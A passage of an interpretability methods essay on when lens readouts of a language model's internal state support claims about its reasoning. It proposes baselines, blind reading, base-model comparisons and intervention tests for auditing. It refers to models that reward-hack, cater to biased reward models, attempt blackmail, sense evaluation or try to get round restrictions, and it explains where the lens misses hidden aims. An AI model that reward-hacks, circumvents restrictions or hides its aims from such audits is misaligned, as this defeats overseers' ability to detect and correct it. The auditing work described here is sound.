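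However, the summary does attribute aims to the model. Fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs contained attempts to get round restrictions or to reach a service improperly, and Anthropic describes these attempts as "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". This reassuring claim about intention needs as much evidence as an alarming one would. Monitoring behaviour can provide some, for instance if the attempts stop once the model has another way to finish the task.

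### Why a clean readout does not clear a model

Gurnee and colleagues give several reasons why a model could have a harmful aim that the Jacobian lens doesn't show. The first is that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes routine. Their experiments suggest that the model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt calls for, and that routine computations bypass it. They add that they can't predict whether a given computation will involve the J-space, so an auditor can't know which kinds of misconduct the lens would miss.

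The lens has trouble with multi-token names and with relations between concepts, so it may miss a hidden plan. The plan may depend on a concept that has no single-token name, or consist of words that look harmless individually.

The logit lens showed neither "reward" nor "bias" in the model that caters to biased reward models, so an auditor using only that lens would have seen nothing wrong. The Jacobian lens showed no deception words on prompts unrelated to coding in any version of the reward-hacking model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this consistent with misconduct specific to coding. That explanation fits the version after safety training, which behaved well in chat-like tests. It fits less well with the version before safety training, which they describe as broadly misaligned. There, the lens seems more likely to have missed the misalignment on prompts unrelated to coding.

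## Checks needed before a readout supports a claim about reasoning

An auditor who finds "fraud" in a readout might claim that the word can be read from the model's internal state, that the model is disposed to say it, that the model uses the concept, or that the model's account of its own reasoning is true. Each claim needs different evidence and has a result that would count against it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
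|---|---|---|
| The word is readable | It ranks high more often than comparable words, and more often than in comparable texts | Comparable words or texts give just as many hits |
| The state disposes the model to say it | Given an occasion, the model says the word more often with this state than without it | Over many occasions, the word is no more likely |
| The model uses the concept | Changing this concept alone changes the result to match | The result stays the same, although the same change works in another task |
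| The model's report is true | Changing the concept changes both the report and the result that the report explains | Only one of the two changes |

### Testing for disposition, use and true report

To test for a disposition, researchers have to give the model a chance to say the word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the Jacobian lens readout just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

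That readout comes from the position just before the answer, so it is close to an ordinary prediction of the next word. Another test by the same researchers leaves a gap between the readout and the answer. In seven prompts, they told the model to choose an item and not reveal it yet. The item it later named was already at or near the top of the readout while the model was processing the instruction. The prompt doesn't determine the choice, so a reader couldn't infer it the way they could infer "spider" from a question about webs. But a model that always chooses the same item would also pass. A stricter version would repeat each prompt until the model makes different choices, and check whether the earlier readouts differ accordingly.

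Showing that a model uses what a readout shows in its reasoning requires an intervention, and a failed intervention counts against use only if there is reason to think it could have worked. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 50 questions with one hidden step, swapping that step for another changed the answer to match 70 percent of the time. The model presumably needed the hidden step in many of the remaining cases too, so one failed swap is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the step.

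Gurnee and colleagues report a more informative failure from a test on eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whatever the task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Since the swap did change the author, this is good evidence that the continuation didn't depend on the part of the state they changed. However, they made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the continuation might have drawn on "Spanish" at the tokens of the passage.

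The same experiment shows why agreement between a readout and a report is not enough. After the swap, the model also answered "French" when asked to name the language of the Spanish passage. This answer matched its altered internal state but was wrong about the text and didn't match the language the model continued writing in.

A test of whether a model's written steps explain its answer has to check both the steps and the answer. Suppose the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Researchers could swap "spider" for "ant" in its internal state before it starts writing out its steps. If it writes about spiders but answers 6, the written steps don't explain the answer. If it writes "ants have six legs" and answers 6, the steps and the answer have changed together. The answer might still come from the written word "ants" alone, so the researchers should also change that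 word back to "spiders" and see whether the answer stays at 6.

### How many hits to expect by chance

Even the weakest claim, that a word is readable, needs a baseline, because a readout contains many words and a transcript contains many readouts. Suppose an auditor is looking for 30 words connected with deception in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. They take the top 25 words at 25 layers and 500 positions, which makes 12,500 readouts. If the words in the readouts were random, the expected number of hits would be

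$$12{,}500 \times 25 \times \frac{30}{100{,}000} \approx 94$$

Even a single target word would turn up about three times, with about a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once. If the auditor had picked one position in advance and read only its 25 layers, the expected number of hits for all 30 words would be about 0.2.

Flexible matching raises the expected number of hits further. Gurnee and colleagues instructed an automated auditor to read the lens for families of related words instead of exact terms. This is sensible, since an idea in a model can surface as many related words. But if each of the 30 words has five acceptable forms, the target list grows to 150 words and the expected number of hits to about 469.

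Real readouts aren't random, but the average of 94 would still hold for any set of them if the auditor drew the 30 target words at random from the vocabulary. Auditors instead choose common English words, whereas much of a vocabulary is code fragments and pieces of words in other languages. They also choose words that suit the subject. In readouts from a transcript about insurance claims, "fraud" will probably appear far more often than expected by chance, even if everyone in the transcript is honest.

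Some words may also be common in readouts regardless of the text. The researchers found that a small set of words ranked near the top of the template lens (the variant that covers longer words) in a large share of transcripts, despite having no apparent relevance to them. They removed these words from the list.

Hits also come in clusters. In the middle layers, the top word at one position is much more likely to be the top word again a few positions later than if the positions were shuffled. One lasting component of the state can therefore produce dozens of hits in one transcript, while another transcript of the same length has none. The automated auditor's instructions describe an idea as more credible if it appears at several layers or nearby positions. This criterion helps filter out isolated noise, but neighbouring hits aren't independent pieces of evidence.

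A better baseline comes from real readouts. The auditor can run the same search on transcripts with the same task, subject and length but without the suspected behaviour, and count the transcripts with hits rather than the total number of hits. Suppose words for deception appear in 15 of 20 suspicious transcripts and in 12 of 20 matched ones. Shuffling the labels at random would put at least 15 of the 27 transcripts with hits in the suspicious group about a quarter of the time, so the difference is weak evidence of deception.

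The check also depends on the choice of comparison words. The hundred unrelated words in Gurnee's score for evaluation awareness correct for states in which the lens gives higher scores to words in general, but they don't correct for the subject of the text. In a text about company accounts, "audit" will outscore "guitar" whatever else the model is computing. A test of whether "fraud" reflects more than the subject should compare it with related words such as "invoice" or "refund".

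Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to unrelated problems. These are a more demanding baseline because they had to pass the same test as the right solution, including the order of the steps.

### Controls on reading

Ideally, the auditor fixes the word list before looking at any readouts. If the auditor doesn't know which words to expect, they can choose them using one set of prompts and test them on another. Gurnee and colleagues didn't split the prompts this way in the blackmail experiment.

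The same applies to layers and scoring rules. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly and colleagues took their layer range from Anthropic's earlier results rather than tuning it to their own labels. But they compared 22 scores. If 22 useless scores were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of looking good, at least one would look good 68 percent of the time. Their scores overlap a lot, so the risk is lower, but the best-performing score still needs a test on new prompts.

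Merely mentioning a concept puts it into the readout almost as often as telling the model to think about it, so the comparison prompts should also contain the word being tested. One of Gurnee's experiments includes this control. The model sees a history of choices between A and B that ends with A, and learns that the last outcome made it happy or sad. The prompt names two strategies, repeating the choice and switching. At the end of the prompt, the readout contains words such as "repeat" if the model was happy and "switch" if it was sad. If the readout only echoed the prompt, both words should appear in both cases. Swapping the two strategies' directions also reversed the model's choice in both cases, which is evidence that the model uses them to choose.

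Comparing a finished model with its base version, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, helps show whether the later training contributed to a word in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave both models a message from a user who had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and reported that the pain was gone. Partway through that sentence, the finished model's readout contained "safe" for the ordinary dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. The base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. The finished model's words therefore depend on the dose, and the difference between the models shows that the later training contributed to them. These comparisons don't show whether the model uses this assessment in its reply. The auditor should also check that the lens recovers known concepts equally well in both models, since a poor lens for the base model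 could produce a similar difference.

An untrained model with random weights can serve as a control for classifiers trained on readouts. Its readouts will be gibberish, but if a classifier trained on them can still separate honest from dishonest transcripts, it is probably using differences in the text that don't depend on what a model has learned.

How strongly a second lens's agreement supports a readout depends on the layer. In the last few layers, the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens agree almost completely because all three are approaching the model's own output step. In the first third, no two of them agree. In the lower middle layers, the Jacobian lens often finds concepts that the logit lens misses, so a concept's absence from the logit lens readout is weak evidence against it. The template lens is a more useful check in the middle layers because it doesn't rely on derivatives.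 But it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, so its agreement on an intermediate step is stronger evidence than its agreement on the answer.

Finally, someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should interpret the lists. A reader who knows that a transcript is about extortion will see "blackmail" in "black", but a blind reader may not. The auditor could mix lists from suspicious and matched transcripts and ask the blind reader to sort them. Random guessing would sort at least eight of ten lists correctly about 5 percent of the time. Blind readers will miss some real signals because they lack context, but their success rate shows how much of the interpretation comes from the words.

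Gurnee's automated auditor was not blind in this sense, because it received the transcript and a set of claims about the model's internal state before it queried the lens to judge those claims. Its scores therefore reflect the transcript and the wording of the claims as well as the readouts. Running the same auditor without the lens, or with readouts from another transcript, would show what the lens contributed.

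### What other methods add

Other interpretability tools can show some of what a list of words leaves out, but they have weaknesses of their own.

#### Sparse autoencoder features

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a state don't have to correspond to words. In Gurnee's analysis, at most about 15 percent of them aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors and didn't simply drive the next word. The rest included features for the variable in a countdown loop and for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A vocabulary readout is unlikely to reveal such information, though the model may need it.

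The features come without names, however, and researchers usually name them by looking at the texts in which they are most active, which can mislead. The feature for hoax articles, which affected how often the model called the blackmail scenario a test, was most active in passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and measurements of the Hubble constant. From those texts alone, researchers could reasonably have labelled it "technical prose", but the Jacobian lens readout suggested a better label. A feature can also combine several representations that ought to be separate, and then any single label will be partly wrong.

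#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which parts of a model's internal state influenced which others on a particular prompt, so it can suggest how concepts are connected. Gurnee and colleagues built one from J-lens vectors for the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Sonnet 4.5. The graph contained 21, 42 and 49, as well as "doubled", which fed into 42. This suggests that the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation.

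They tested the graph with swaps:

| Swap | Answer that should follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| 17 or 4 → another number | the new sum, doubled, plus 7 | almost no effect |

The second and third rows are unusually good evidence that the model uses the intermediate numbers. Both swaps put in 63, but the answer changed according to which step the number replaced. A general push towards "63" would have had much the same effect in both cases. The order of the readouts and the patching experiment in Opus 4.5 had left some doubt about whether the later steps depend on 21. The swaps remove most of that doubt for Sonnet 4.5, although they don't show whether 126 appeared as the new intermediate result.

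The graph alone would have been less convincing. Most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the state that the J-lens vectors don't cover. The link from "doubled" to 42 was weak, even though the swap showed that "doubled" mattered a great deal. The method also sometimes picks a near miss while a concept is still forming, and the researchers grouped "26" and "29" under the node for 21. Graphs like this provide hypotheses to test with interventions.

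#### Descriptions in sentences

Some tools describe an internal state in sentences, so they can express relations such as "the user is lying about the invoice". The natural-language autoencoder uses one model to turn the state into text and a second that tries to rebuild the state from that text. Researchers train the two together and reward accurate reconstruction. The first model can learn to write things that are not in the state if the second learns to use them, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, so a fluent and specific description may be false.

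In one transcript, a user writes in English about despair and drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Claude Opus 4.6 replies in Russian. The natural-language autoencoder's output indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the prompt, before the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens gave no specifically Russian words at those positions, and the auditor using the lens rejected the claim. That auditor scored 6.0 out of 10 on this transcript, while the auditor using the autoencoder scored 9.9.

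Since the answer key came from the autoencoder, we can't tell from the scores whether the lens missed a real representation or the autoencoder described one that doesn't exist. One test would be to cut the prompt off before "vodka" and sample many replies from the model. If it still answered in Russian much more often than it does to similar messages, that would support the autoencoder's description.

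The way a question is phrased can influence the answer from an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's internal states. Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle whether the model being studied believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Because an oracle may favour an option for its position in the question, they asked with the options in both orders and averaged the scores. This removes the order bias, but the oracle might still have guessed the answer from what the state reveals about the prompt's subject.

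#### When agreement counts

Agreement between two tools is much stronger evidence when they are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose each tool raises a false alarm on 10 percent of harmless transcripts. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on only 1 percent. But if both respond to the word "fraud" in the prompt, they may raise false alarms on the same transcripts, and both would then raise one on 10 percent.

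The near-perfect agreement that Li and colleagues found between the logit lens and the tuned lens adds little evidence, because both project the same state onto the same vocabulary. Patchscopes is a more independent check, but reading methods alone can't show that the model uses what they detect. An intervention can show this, though it may damage the model in ways that reading can't. A behavioural test that leaves the state unchanged avoids that damage but reveals less about the cause. A claim supported by a readout, an intervention and a behavioural test is therefore much stronger than one supported by three readouts.

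### "Damn" after a failure to suppress a thought

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence, and both "bridge" and "damn" appeared in the readout. The word "damn" alone is not enough to show that the model noticed it had failed to suppress the thought and was annoyed.

They repeated the experiment with 40 concepts, 30 famous names and 10 common nouns. For comparison, they told the model to think about the same concepts, and they also ran everything on the base model. A word counted if it ranked in the top five at any token of the copied sentence and any middle layer.

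| Word in the readout | Finished model, told not to think | Base model, told not to think | Either model, told to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| "damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |
| any word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |

Chance doesn't explain why these words appeared. The sentence has about 11 tokens, and the range contains about 14 of the layers the researchers usually sample, so each trial has about 150 readouts. If each readout contained five words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, "damn" would appear in fewer than 1 percent of trials. If 20 tokens begin with "fail", at least one would appear in about 14 percent, which is close to the base model's 17 percent. But the trials with the opposite instruction are a better baseline than this calculation, because they had just as many readouts and contained none of these words.

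Few people would list "damn" in advance, so the researchers probably chose it after noticing it in readouts. The differences between the two models are too large for that choice to fully explain them, and testing a new set of concepts would settle the question. The copied text can't explain the differences either, because both models copied the sentence perfectly in every trial.

The experiment shows that these words are readable, depend on the instruction not to think of something, and are much more common in the finished model. The lens also gives some evidence that the model is disposed to say them, although nobody gave it an occasion to.

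Researchers told a model not to think of a concept and found words such as "fail" in its readouts, but they concede they haven't shown that these words result from the failure itself and not from the instruction more generally. The forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful attempts for comparison. The base model failed about as often, but far fewer of these words appeared in its readouts, so failure alone isn't enough to produce them reliably. Training as an assistant may have taught the model to monitor itself, or it may have strengthened an association between such instructions and words like "fail".

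Some further controls would need only new prompts. In a related experiment, the same researchers tried prompts that merely mention a concept or call it irrelevant, but they report how often the concept appeared, not how often "damn" did. A prompt could forbid something the model easily avoids, such as adding a comma to the copied sentence. If "fail" still appeared, it would probably come from the prohibition. Another prompt could describe a woman who is trying not to think of the bridge. "Damn" in that readout would suggest an association with the situation, since the model would have nothing to suppress.

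The decisive experiment would keep the instruction the same and vary whether the model fails:

1. Tell the model not to think about the bridge, and remove the directions for the bridge from its state while it copies the sentence.
2. As a control, give it the same instruction but remove the directions for an unrelated concept that are equally strong.
3. Check with a separate measure, such as a trained probe, that the first removal took away the thought of the bridge and not just the word.

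If "damn" and "fail" are responses to failure, they should become rare in the first condition and stay common in the second. If they stay equally common in both, and the probe confirms that the thought was gone, the failure interpretation is wrong. The words are also unlikely to be a reaction to the bridge if they regularly appear before it does.

Even a positive result would show only that the state registers the failure. To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers could afterwards ask it a yes-or-no question about whether it managed not to think of the bridge. If it claimed success more often when the directions for "damn" and "fail" were removed, but not when other directions of equal strength were, its answer would depend on the "damn" and "fail" directions. The experiment would still give no reason to call the state annoyance.
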